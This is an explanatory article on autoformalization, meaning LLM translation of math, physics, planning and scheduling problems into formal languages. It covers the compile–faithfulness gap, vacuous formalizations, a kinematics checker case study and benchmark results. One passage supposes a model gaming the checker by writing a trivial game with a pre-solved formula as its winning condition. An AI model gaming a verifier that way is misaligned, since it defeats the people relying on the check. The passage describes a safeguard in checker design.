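# Autoformalization with large language models: turning problem statements into formal models, and what the success rates mean

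## What translating a problem into a formal language involves

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of a problem or claim from ordinary language into a formal language, so that a computer can check or solve it. People have long done this translation by hand, which is slow. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) put the work on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, at more than 20 person-years. Since 2022, most attempts to automate the translation have used large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The resulting formal text is the *formal version* of the problem, usually called a *formal model* when it describes a situation such as a moving object or a schedule.

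### Languages, checkers and solvers

A formal language has an exact grammar and an exact meaning for every expression the grammar allows. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on translation into such languages. They also require the target language to have rules of inference, so that a program can derive new expressions from old ones. Lean and Isabelle, two languages for mathematics, meet that condition, as do Prolog, a language for logic programs, and PDDL, which describes planning problems by their starting state, goal and available actions.

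A *parser* is a program that checks whether a text follows a language's grammar, catching errors such as a missing bracket or a misplaced keyword. A *type checker* checks whether the text combines its objects legally. Every object has a type (number, function, true-or-false statement), and taking the square root of a true-or-false statement is an error even if the grammar is correct. In Lean, the two checks are stages of one process, and text that passes both *compiles*. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and a later stage rewrites the tree in a much simpler core language. Most type errors surface in that later stage.

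A *proof assistant* is a formal language together with a program that checks proofs written in it. One small component, the kernel, checks every inference, so bugs in the surrounding tools should not let a false step through. Lean is the proof assistant with the most evidence on autoformalization, and most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Kernels can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair, in July 2026, of a flaw that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. For translation, though, the bigger risk is that the proof is sound but the formal statement does not match the original problem.

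A *solver* searches for the answer itself, whereas a proof assistant checks a proof that somebody supplies, but the solver's language is narrower. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers work very well on chip designs, but, as Szegedy points out, they cannot prove even that a + b = b + a for all integers, because the claim covers infinitely many pairs. SMT solvers such as Z3 add arithmetic and data structures. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes their automation as powerful, but only within the fragments of logic they support. A solver answers only the formal version of the problem, so if the translation dropped a condition, the solver works without it and the output doesn't show that it is missing.

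### One school problem, translated well and badly

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, gave language models a grade-school problem. The girls at a school line up in rows of eight, and seven remain. How many remain if they line up in rows of four? PaLM, a Google model of the time, produced this in the language of Isabelle:

```
fixes n::nat
assumes "n mod 8 = 7"
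shows "n mod 4 = 3"
```

The keyword `fixes` introduces a name, `n`, for the number of girls. The double colon gives its type, `nat`, which is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. `assumes` marks the given facts, and `shows` marks the statement to prove. `mod` is the remainder after division, so `n mod 8 = 7` means that dividing n by 8 leaves 7. The quotation marks only separate the formulas from the keywords. The claim is true because if n = 8k + 7 for some whole number k, then n = 4(2k + 1) + 3.

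In Lean the same statement looks like this:

```
theorem rows (n : ℕ) (h : n % 8 = 7) : n % 4 = 3 := sorry
```

Here `rows` and `h` are labels for the theorem and its assumption, `ℕ` is the type of natural numbers and `%` is the remainder. The claim follows the colon outside the brackets, and the proof belongs after `:=`. Lean uses `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and the line compiles with a warning. Translated statements often come in this form, in which case compiling does not even show that the statement is true.

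The translation settles several things that the English left to the reader. It drops the girls and the school and expresses "remain" as a remainder. The formula also covers n = 7, a school too small to fill a row of eight, which a strict reader might exclude but which does no harm. The translation also turns the question into a statement, because a theorem in a proof assistant must be a claim. Wu and colleagues therefore added the answer, 3, to the problem text before asking for a translation. Otherwise, the model would have had to solve the problem in order to translate it.

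Suppose the draft had contained `assumes "n mod = 7"`. The divisor is missing, so the parser would stop with an error message, and nobody would mistake the draft for a finished translation. The assumption `"n mod 8 = True"` is grammatical but fails in the type checker, because a number cannot equal a truth value.

Suppose instead that the last line had been `shows "n mod 2 = 1"`. This version compiles and is easy to prove, since any number that leaves 7 on division by 8 is odd, but the problem was not about whether the number of girls is odd. Swapping the assumption and the conclusion of the correct version gives a statement that also compiles but is false, since 3 leaves 3 on division by 4 and does not leave 7 on division by 8. The false version is less dangerous because attempts to prove it fail and a search for counterexamples finds n = 3 almost at once. Neither test catches the mistake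 in the claim about odd numbers, because that claim is true.

A *vacuous* version is true only because its assumptions can never hold. It is easy to swap the two numbers in the assumption by mistake, which gives `assumes "n mod 7 = 8"`. No n satisfies this, because the remainder after division by 7 is at most 6. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so `n mod 4 = 3` and `n mod 4 = 2` can both be proved. Anyone who takes a successful proof as the sign of a good translation will wrongly accept this one.

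A formal version can be correct even if its assumptions are impossible. Wu and colleagues also gave Codex, an OpenAI model, an Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex correctly translated it into a theorem that assumes such an f exists and concludes `False`. That assumption can never hold either, but here proving that it can't hold is the problem itself.

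### Compiling and being faithful

A formal version *compiles* if the parser and the type checker accept it. It is *faithful* if it states the same claim or problem as the source text. The *compile–faithfulness gap* is the share of drafts that compile minus the share that judges find faithful, and it measures how many drafts compile but are not faithful.

A computer can check whether a draft compiles, but nobody has an equivalent test for faithfulness. Mensfelt and colleagues think a fully formal test is impossible even in principle, because the meaning of ordinary language is itself informal. Their definition of autoformalization therefore includes a criterion E, which specifies what counts as "the same meaning" for a given task, and a validation criterion V, a stand-in for E that can be computed. For logic puzzles, V may be a comparison of the solver's verdict (true, false or uncertain)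 with the known answer, though a wrong translation can produce the right verdict by luck. One project tested translated planning actions, such as flying an airplane between two airports, by solving sample problems with both the translated action and a trusted version, then checking whether each set of plans also worked with the other version. A wrong translation is much less likely to pass this test by accident, but the test requires a trusted version.

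Checking a proof is separate from checking that its formal statement is right, however long the proof is. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four counts. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two comparison tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. For the fourth, that Mathlib's statement is correct, the paper relies on vetting by experts in Lean and number theory.

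Without such a vetted statement, a theorem's name is little evidence of what was proved. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce Lean proofs, points out how easy it is to write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something else. If a claim is not already in Mathlib, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches it. Similarly, even the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, meant for cases where someone may be trying to cheat, depends on the user supplying a statement free of human error.

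### Statements, proofs and whole papers

The rows-of-eight example translates a *statement*. Translating a *proof* means rendering each step of a written argument and filling in the steps that human readers supply. The kernel is a great help because it often rejects garbled steps. But an accepted proof may have little to do with the written one, so some users also want every sentence of the original to have a formal counterpart with the same meaning. Jiang and colleagues distinguish both kinds of translation from *proof generation*, the search for any proof of a statement that is already formal, which involves no translation.

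Translating a whole paper or theory requires new definitions. The school problem needed none because Isabelle and Lean already define remainders. A research paper introduces its own notions, and Szegedy observed that such papers also leave "basic terminology" to textbooks, hide assumptions in distant passages and sometimes use one notation in subtly different senses. The translator has to write the missing definitions and make them consistent with those already in the library. An error in one definition changes the meaning of every theorem that depends on it, even when the theorem's own text matches the source exactly.

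### Prompts, samples and temperature

A user gets a translation from a language model by writing a *prompt*, the text that the model continues. Wu and colleagues' prompt contained a few completed translations, called *few-shot examples*, followed by the English problem and a request for an Isabelle version.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. One complete output is a *sample*, or draft. The user can set the *temperature*, a number that controls how the model picks. At temperature T, a token with original probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that after `"n` a model gives 0.6 to `div`, the whole-number quotient, and 0.4 to the correct `mod`. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. Temperature 0.5 changes them to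 about 0.69 and 0.31, and temperature 2 to about 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so it writes `div` every time.

Wu and colleagues used temperature 0. Higher temperatures produce different drafts on different runs, and some may be right when the most likely draft is wrong. Different drafts can also make the same statement with different names or in a different arrangement.

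### Where the idea came from, and what people want it for

Szegedy traces the idea to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in 1961 called checking mathematical proofs one of the most interesting potential uses of computers. Doctoral theses in 1990 and 2004 tackled the translation problem, but Szegedy judges that they did not reach even partially useful solutions. In the 2010s, Cezary Kaliszyk, Josef Urban and others built translators from probabilistic grammars. Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) trained what they believed were the first neural networks for the task. Mensfelt and colleagues date the term "autoformalization" to their paper, *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*.

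Hardly any matched pairs of informal and formal mathematics existed to train on, so Wang and colleagues generated about a million by using existing software to turn formal text from Mizar, an older proof assistant, into readable LaTeX sentences. Their best network reproduced the Mizar text exactly for 65.73% of 105,247 test sentences. Overlap with the training data inflates that figure, since 54.3% of the test sentences also occurred there. A slightly weaker configuration scored 57.68% overall but only 37.64% on sentences it had not seen in training. On the other hand, exact matching understates accuracy because it counts correct translations in different words as failures, and the researchers found many of these. The more serious limit is that software wrote the informal sentences, in patterns far more regular than any human author's.

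Szegedy's 2020 paper turned the task into a research programme. A translator would propose several formal candidates for each sentence, a prover would try to prove or refute them, and the system would learn from candidates that were provable but not trivial. Szegedy also saw that if this filter is too weak, the translator trains on its own mistakes and gets steadily worse. The filter must reject statements like the vacuous school problem. Two years later, Wu and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could do some of the translating with no matched training data beyond a few examples in the prompt.

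The most direct use of a formal translation is as input to solvers and provers, which cannot process English. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal, but human experts had first translated the problems into formal language. If a translation is wrong, even a correct solution to it answers a different problem from the original.

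Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, emphasize checking language models' own reasoning, which can be fluent but wrong. For example, a model might argue that all squares have four sides and all four-sided things are shapes, so all squares are shapes. Once each sentence is a formula, the automatic prover Prover9 can confirm that the conclusion follows from the two premises. They also discuss software, where a translator could turn an English description of what a program should do into a specification, and a checker could test the code against it. If the specification is wrong, the checker can approve a faulty program.

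Translation errors matter least when the translations are used to train theorem provers. Wu and colleagues had Codex translate competition problems, let a prover search for proofs of the translations, and trained the prover on the proofs it found. The prover's success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems that people had formalized by hand, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. Jiang and colleagues list a later system that solved 243 of the benchmark's 244 test problems. Only 38 of the 150 translations that Wu and colleagues inspected by hand were perfect, but a mistranslated problem with a valid proof is still a theorem, and a prover can learn from it.

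## A complete case: school physics problems turned into checkable models

In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) covered every stage of the translation, from the English text to a formal model and a judgment of its meaning. They had language models translate 20 problems in kinematics, which describes motion without considering the forces that cause it, into a formal language for moving objects. The problems come from undergraduate textbooks and problem sets, though the one worked through below needs only school algebra.

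Kabra and colleagues' larger aim is safer robots and vehicles. Someone verifying a program already has a precise object to verify, but someone verifying a self-driving car needs a formal model of the car and its surroundings first. They see writing that model, which is difficult and error-prone, as the bottleneck.

### The problem and its answer

A point covers half of a distance at velocity v0. It covers the rest at velocity v1 for half of the remaining time and at velocity v2 for the other half. What is its mean velocity over the whole trip?

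Call half the distance h. The first half takes the time h/v0. In the second half the point spends some time s at v1 and the same time s at v2, so (v1 + v2)·s = h, and s = h/(v1 + v2). The whole trip therefore covers 2h in the time h/v0 + 2h/(v1 + v2). Dividing distance by time makes h cancel, which leaves

vavg = 2·v0·(v1 + v2) / (2·v0 + v1 + v2)

With v0 = 2, v1 = 3 and v2 = 5 metres per second, the formula gives 32/12 = 8/3. On a 16-metre trip, the first 8 metres take 4 seconds and the other 8 take 2 seconds, one at 3 metres per second and one at 5. The average speed is therefore 16/6 = 8/3 metres per second, which matches the formula.

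### The same motion as a game

The target language is differential game logic (dGL), which describes systems that move continuously but can also change abruptly, like a point whose velocity jumps from v0 to v1. A dGL formula contains a game, written much like a short program, and a condition for winning it. The game can have two players, traditionally called Angel and Demon. Angel tries to reach the goal, and Demon represents anything that may get in the way, such as unpredictable surroundings or a slow controller.

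*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on designing safe controllers, gives a small two-player game. An object is at position x. Demon sets its velocity to 1 or −1, then Angel lets it move for any duration from zero upwards, and Angel wins if it ends at 0. Demon picks 1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative, so the object never reaches 0. Angel can win only if the object starts at 0, by choosing a duration of zero.

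The mean-velocity problem needs only Angel. This is the first formal model of it that Kabra and colleagues present, with some variables renamed and labels on the right:

```
⟨ x := 0; y := 0;                          setup
  {x' = v0, y' = vavg}; h := x;            phase 0
  t := 0; {x' = v1, y' = vavg, t' = 1};    phase 1
  m := t; {x' = v2, y' = vavg, t' = 1};    phase 2
  ?t = 2·m; ?x = 2·h                       tests
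⟩ y = x                                    win when
```

The sign `:=` gives a variable a value. Curly brackets enclose continuous motion, where `x'` is the rate at which x changes and Angel decides how long the motion lasts. A question mark introduces a test, and Angel loses at once if the test fails. The angle brackets around the game mean that the whole formula is true if Angel has a way to play that ends with `y = x`.

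Here x is the position of the point, and y is the position of an imaginary companion that travels at the constant velocity vavg. Both start at 0. In phase 0 the point moves at v0 until Angel stops it, and `h := x` records how far it got. In phase 1 a clock, t, starts and the point moves at v1. Then `m := t` records the time of the switch, and in phase 2 the point moves at v2 while the clock keeps running. The test `?t = 2·m` checks that phases 1 and 2 took equally long, and `?x = 2·h` checks that the whole trip covers twice the distance of phase 0. Angel wins if the companion and the point end in the same place, which for a trip of nonzero duration happens only if vavg is the mean velocity.

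The game doesn't assign values to v0, v1, v2 or vavg, so they can be any numbers, and the whole formula is a condition on them. If the translation is right, the formula holds exactly when vavg has the value derived above. Wu and colleagues had to add the answer to the school problem before translating it. In dGL, the translation can leave the answer out, and a checker can later test whether the formal model leads to it.

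### A fault that no parser can find

This formal model is grammatical and seems to follow the text closely, but it is wrong. Whatever the value of vavg, Angel can run phase 0 for zero seconds, so h is 0, and then do the same with phases 1 and 2. Both tests compare 0 with 0 and pass. The point and its companion are both still at 0, so Angel wins. The formula is therefore always true. It is vacuous, like the school problem with the impossible remainder, but here the cause is a goal that Angel can reach without doing anything.

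With v0 = 2, v1 = 3 and v2 = 5, Angel can win a trip of nonzero length only if vavg = 8/3. This does not rule out other values of vavg, because the formula requires only that Angel has *some* way to win.

Kabra and colleagues attribute the error to `h := x`, which lets Angel choose how far the point travels by choosing when to stop. They replace it with a test, `?h = x`. Now h is a fixed number like v0, and Angel must stop phase 0 exactly when the point has covered that distance.

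### Working backwards to the answer

The checker finds such faults by *symbolic execution*. It runs the game with symbols in place of numbers, working backwards from the end, and computes the condition under which Angel can win.

For the repaired game, the tests and the goal together require x = y, t = 2m and x = 2h at the finish. Phase 2 adds v2·r to x, vavg·r to y and r to t, where r is the duration that Angel chooses. Since m is the clock reading at the start of phase 2, the requirement t = 2m forces r to equal the duration of phase 1. Call that duration s, and the duration of phase 0 q. Working back through the other lines leaves three equations:

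- v0·q = h
- (v1 + v2)·s = h
- vavg·(q + 2s) = 2h

Angel can win exactly when some nonnegative q and s satisfy all three. Solving the first two for q and s and substituting into the third gives the textbook formula, as long as no divisor is zero. The checker, which uses the solver Z3 and the mathematics program Mathematica, tests whether the two conditions are equivalent. This test rejects a game that Angel always wins, because it allows wrong answers, and a game that Angel can never win, because it excludes the right one. Kabra and colleagues note that replacing "at most" with "less than" in one place can leave a model with no possible runs.

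Even the repaired game fails the test, because the textbook answer depends on conditions that the textbook does not state. If h is 0, Angel can again win by standing still, whatever vavg is. If v0 is 0 and h is positive, the point never reaches the halfway mark and Angel always loses, yet the textbook formula gives a mean velocity of 0. If v1 + v2 is not positive, the point never finishes the second half. The final version therefore begins with three assumptions:

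```
(h > 0 ∧ v0 > 0 ∧ v1 + v2 > 0) →
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and the arrow means that the rest of the formula only has to hold under these conditions. The conditions require the sum of v1 and v2 to be positive, but v1 or v2 alone may be negative, so the point may move backwards for a while. With v1 = −1 and v2 = 9, the mean velocity is still 8/3.

### What the comparison can miss

A draft could pass this test without describing any motion. The language model does not see the expected solution, but it may well be able to solve a textbook problem itself. It could then write a game in which nothing happens and use the solved formula as the winning condition. To guard against this, the checker also counts the variables that the game changes. Kabra and colleagues set a minimum for each problem. The minimum for the mean-velocity problem is two, since any sensible model changes the point's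 position and the time. This check is weak, because a draft could still change two variables to no purpose and then state the answer.

The checker also relies on the assumptions in the draft. A draft that assumed v1 = v2 could treat the second half of the trip as one stretch at a single velocity and still agree with the textbook wherever that assumption holds. Kabra and colleagues describe no test for assumptions that are too strong. They do acknowledge that the checker sometimes rejects a reasonable model for lacking an assumption the textbook took for granted.

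A symbolic answer is still a much stricter standard than a numerical one. In optimization, where a program looks for the cheapest or most profitable plan, researchers often run a generated model on one set of data and compare the result with the known optimum. *ORGEval* (2025) gives examples of fundamentally flawed models that return the right number. The mean-velocity problem shows how this can happen. If a translator misreads "half the time" as "half the remaining distance", the right and wrong models both give 8/3 when v0 = 2 and v1 = v2 = 4. With v1 = 3 and v2 = 5, the right model still gives 8/3, but the wrong one gives 60/23, about 2.61. A single test with v1 = v2 would miss the error, but comparing formulas would catch it because that covers all velocities at once.

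However, a draft can give the right answer and still describe the wrong motion. The text puts the stretch at v0 first, but a draft that put it last would have the same mean velocity and would pass. In the 16-metre trip, the point covers 6 metres in the first 3 seconds according to the text and 10 metres according to that draft, so a question about its position at 3 seconds would reveal the error. Kabra and colleagues call a pass a strong signal, especially when somebody also reviews the model by hand.

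The model must also fit the real world. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), deciding whether formal definitions and approximations express the intended physics takes scientific judgment and empirical evidence. Kabra and colleagues point out that physical models have one advantage over pure mathematics here, because engineers can run the machine and compare its measured movements with the predicted ones.

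### From the English text to an accepted draft

Kabra and colleagues rewrote the problems before any language model saw them, so that each text described a situation instead of asking for a value. They also changed numbers where necessary to make the answers rational, since rounding could upset the automatic check. Their rewritten mean-velocity problem has an object A that makes the trip and an object B that starts, finishes and travels for the same time at the uniform velocity vavg. It ends with an instruction to leave vavg as a free variable. Object B is the companion y in the formal model and does not appear in the original wording, so the rewriting does part of the translator's work. The success rates therefore apply to texts that people had already prepared for modelling.

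The rewritten text goes into a prompt along with a list of common dGL syntax mistakes and their fixes. The prompt can also contain up to four solved examples, taken from problems outside the 20. The language model writes a draft, which goes to the parser of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dGL.

If the parser rejects the draft, the pipeline turns the error into a short message, for example that the formula contains an unsupported character and should use only ASCII, the basic keyboard characters. A second prompt then gives the language model the problem, every failed draft so far with its message, and up to two examples of successful repairs. The pipeline discards the draft after three failed repair attempts.

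If a draft parses, it is compared with the known solution and its changing variables are counted. The results never go back to the language model, so it gets help with grammar but no feedback on problems such as a player being able to win by standing still.

Kabra and colleagues ran this process five times independently on each problem, at temperature 1. Each run uses one call to the language model for the first draft and up to three for repairs, so a problem takes from 5 calls, if every first draft parses, to 20. Running one model with one type of prompt on the whole set therefore takes between 100 and 400 calls.

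### Results

The test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. The last is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 4 of the 20 problems (20%), GPT-4.1 solved 9 (45%) and o3 solved 14 (70%). Without examples, GPT-4o solved none and the other two also did worse. Kabra and colleagues expect dGL text to be scarce on the internet, which probably explains why a few examples help so much.

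A problem counts as solved if at least one of the five drafts passes the checker. This is generous because an engineer with a new problem has no known solution to help identify the good draft. The set is also small, so one problem shifts a score by five percentage points.

o3 with examples solved 14 of the 20 problems, and no model solved the other six with either prompt. The best drafts for those six may have been right, but they were too complex for the checker to decide. The checker stops after three minutes and gives up on expressions it cannot execute symbolically. If every draft it accepted was faithful, o3's real score was between 14 and 20.

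The obstacle differs from problem to problem. Two of the six are optimization problems, one of them about the launch angle at which a boat drifts least. In a natural model, Demon names an angle and Angel tries to find a better one, so Demon wins only by naming the best angle. The number of possible courses of the game then multiplies quickly. For each course, the checker must remove phrases such as "there is a duration r" from the resulting condition, and the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

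Another two problems involve motion whose equations are not polynomials. In one, three drones start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each flies towards the next until they collide. The direction from one drone to another depends on the distance between them, which brings in a square root that the checker cannot handle. Describing each drone by its distance from the centre could avoid this difficulty, because that distance shrinks at a constant rate. Kabra and colleagues suggest guiding the language model towards such changes of coordinates. The last two problems have complicated motion, in one case with three phases and an acceleration that changes over time.

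All of these scores are from 2025. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the 20 problems.

Most of the same researchers have since worked on proof, the step after translation. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 five difficult dGL theorems, including ones about train brakes and the coolant of a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. GPT-5 proved all five when it could try a proof, read the prover's output, and summarize what had gone wrong before trying again. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant theorem. The experiment didn't test translation, because the formal models were supplied. But several of the proofs handle non-polynomial motion by finding an invariant,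 a property that stays true however long the motion lasts, and Kabra and colleagues had proposed using invariants to extend their checker. Adding a prover of this kind to the checker might settle some of the six open cases.

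## Choosing the formal language and the model that translates

Game logic was a natural choice for Kabra and colleagues, who needed a language for continuous motion. Most problems allow a wider choice. A meeting timetable, for example, can become a set of constraints for a solver, a planning problem or an ordinary Python program. The language that suits the problem best in theory may be one that language models write badly.

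### The main languages and what their checkers return

Mathematics usually goes into Lean or Isabelle. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give this Lean version of a textbook exercise (the theorem's name is shortened here):

```
theorem neg_one {R : Type*} [Ring R] (a : R) :
    (-1) * a = -a := by sorry
```

`R` is any ring (a system whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply), and `a` is any element of `R`. Lean returns either error messages or, as in this case, only the warning about the missing proof.

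Arguments in everyday sentences often go into first-order logic, which has symbols for "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). "Every student passed some exam, and Ada is a student" becomes:

```
∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
Student(ada)
```

A prover also needs a conclusion to test, such as `∃y Passed(ada, y)`. It returns a proof if the conclusion follows. Otherwise, it may find a counterexample or run out of time.

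Timetables and number puzzles suit SMT solvers such as Z3. Suppose someone wants the earliest one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00, and 9:00 to 10:00 is taken. Through Z3's Python interface, the core of the formal version is:

```
opt.add(start >= 9, start + 1 <= 17, Or(start + 1 <= 9, start >= 10))
opt.minimize(start)
```

Z3 returns `sat` (satisfiable) and the value 10 for `start`. It would return `unsat` if no value met the constraints, and `unknown` if it could not decide.

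In PDDL, the planning language, each action has conditions and effects. These two lines belong to the action of picking up a block `?b`:

```
:precondition (and (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (handempty))
:effect (and (holding ?b) (not (ontable ?b)) (not (clear ?b)) (not (handempty)))
```

A planner returns a list of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, or reports that it found none.

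Optimization problems become mathematical programs, which consist of variables, constraints and a quantity to maximize or minimize. If a chair takes 2 hours to make and earns 30 euros, a table takes 3 hours and earns 50, and the workshop has 40 hours, the heart of the program in the modelling language MiniZinc is:

```
constraint 2*chairs + 3*tables <= 40;
solve maximize 30*chairs + 50*tables;
```

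A solver returns 2 chairs and 12 tables, for 660 euros.

For software, the usual target is a *contract*, a condition that a piece of code must meet. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, translate English sentences into contracts for Java. One of their sentences concerns a method that inserts an element into a list: if the index is valid, the value at that index afterwards will be the inserted element. In the Java Modeling Language, a correct version is:

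```
//@ ensures 0 <= index && index <= \old(size())
//@     ==> Objects.equals(get(index), element);
```

`\old(size())` is the length of the list before the insertion. A compiler can find a stray bracket, and a test generator then runs the method on many inputs and returns any that break the contract. One draft in Liu and colleagues' example uses a plainer form of equality that crashes when the inserted element is `null`, Java's empty value. Another requires the index to be less than the old length, so it doesn't cover insertion at the end of the list.

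### Expressive power, familiarity and definitions

A language that can express more usually leaves more work to the user. Tan (2026) describes this trade-off for software in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Dafny and Verus, two languages for verified programs, use automatic solvers for routine logic, which makes proofs faster to write but limits what the languages can express. The proof assistants Lean and Rocq allow a wider range of reasoning but require the user to supply more of it. Ordinary PDDL is also limited in what it can express. It has trouble with numerical limits, so if a block-stacking puzzle includes one, the model has to restate it as yes-or-no facts before writing the program.

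Solver strength matters less than one might expect, at least when several languages can express the problem. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, then ran each program on many data sets, 4,577 in all. Each model wrote one version in plain Python, designing the search itself, and two versions that described the constraints and left the search to the same solver, part of Google's OR-Tools. Those two differed only in whether the model wrote the constraints in Python or in MiniZinc. The table gives the share of cases with a correct answer within 256 seconds and, in brackets, the share of returned answers that were wrong.

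| Format | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python with OR-Tools | 70% (11%) | 72% (12%) | 44% (16%) |
| Plain Python | 63% (19%) | 61% (14%) | 29% (39%) |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52% (8%) | 54% (8%) | 30% (11%) |

Since the solver is the same in the top and bottom rows, Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the models are with each language. MiniZinc was made for such problems, but the models were presumably trained on far more Python. The MiniZinc programs produced answers less often, but those answers were the most reliable. Asking the models for too much can also make the results worse. When the prompt in the same experiment also asked for a fast search, the median speed-up was at most 12%, and DeepSeek's score with OR-Tools fell from 44% to 37%. Some programs had gained shortcuts that cut off correct solutions.

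Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, varied the notation more finely. For example, the rule that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear is `(green & clear).implies(forward)` in CPMpy, a Python library, and `-1 -2 3 0` in DIMACS, the standard input format of SAT solvers. In the DIMACS version, the numbers stand for the three variables, a minus sign means "not" and the 0 ends the line. They scored each formula by how well the cases it allows match the cases the correct formula allows, with 1 as a perfect match. On their own benchmark, CPMpy averaged 0.58 and DIMACS 0.36, although DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors. The ranking changed on a set of logic puzzles generated from simple formulas, where plain written formulas came first with 0.92, ahead of all the Python libraries. These scores are averages over several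 open models, which differ from one another more than the formats do.

The target language also needs the right definitions. Lean users can draw on Mathlib, but the model has to refer correctly to the library's contents. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues show Claude 4 calling a nonexistent Lean function, `Nat.ceil_div`, when translating a problem about ordering donuts. When the library lacks a concept, someone must define it first. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formalization of a recent theorem in advanced mathematics, in which expert mathematicians needed a month to state one intermediate theorem in Lean.

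First-order logic has no standard library of everyday notions, so each translator invents a vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives two alternatives to the formula above for the sentence about students and exams. One has a single property, `PassedSomeExam(x)`, which can't specify the exam. The other adds grades. All three formulas are correct, but a program that compares them symbol by symbol will treat them as different. Mixing vocabularies also blocks inference, because a conclusion that uses `Passed` cannot follow from a premise that uses `PassedSomeExam` without a rule connecting the two. For a set of related sentences, Brunello and colleagues therefore separate choosing the vocabulary from translating with it.

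### Checking the answer afterwards

Some answers are easy to check without trusting the translation. A person can compare a proposed meeting time with everybody's calendar in a minute, and a simulator can run a plan step by step, if a reliable simulator exists. It is harder to check that a value is optimal. Confirming that 2 chairs and 12 tables fit into 40 hours does not show that no better combination exists, so the user depends on the solver and on the constraints being right.

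The choice of language affects how often a program returns a wrong answer with no sign of failure. In the table above, 39% of the answers returned by DeepSeek's plain Python programs were wrong, against 11% for its MiniZinc programs. Someone who cannot check the answers independently may prefer a language whose programs fail more often but do so visibly, by returning no answer.

When a test breaks a software contract, either the translation or the code may be wrong. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming that the given code satisfies its contract, because that assumption defeats the purpose of writing contracts to find bugs.

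### Whether to formalize at all

A model can also skip the translation and answer directly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 400 problems, 100 each from calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. Six models attempted each problem in three ways, by answering directly, by writing a Python program to find the answer, and by writing code for the Z3 solver. Four were reasoning models: GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers wrote out every constraint by hand, so any valid answer counted on the three planning tasks. The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution.

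Formalizing did worse than direct solving in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a dataset, and in 4 of the 8 pairings for the other two models. These counts add up to 16 of 24, but the paper's abstract gives 15. Python code did better than Z3 code in 15 of the 24 pairings, although Z3 is designed for solving constraints.

The result is surprising because translation ought to scale better. The work of stating constraints grows with the length of the text, while the number of possible answers grows exponentially. Yet in 10 of 12 pairings, the Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Mistakes in individual constraints may explain this. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 95% of Qwen3's errors of meaning were constraints it had written down wrongly, often by misreading a time.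 Such errors accumulate, so a model that gets each constraint right 98% of the time gets 20 constraints all right about 67% of the time, and 40 only about 45%.

Even in this study, formalizing did better on meeting planning (seeing as many friends as possible in one day across San Francisco) for the two reasoning models whose errors the researchers examined most closely. It also helped Qwen2.5, the weakest of the six models.

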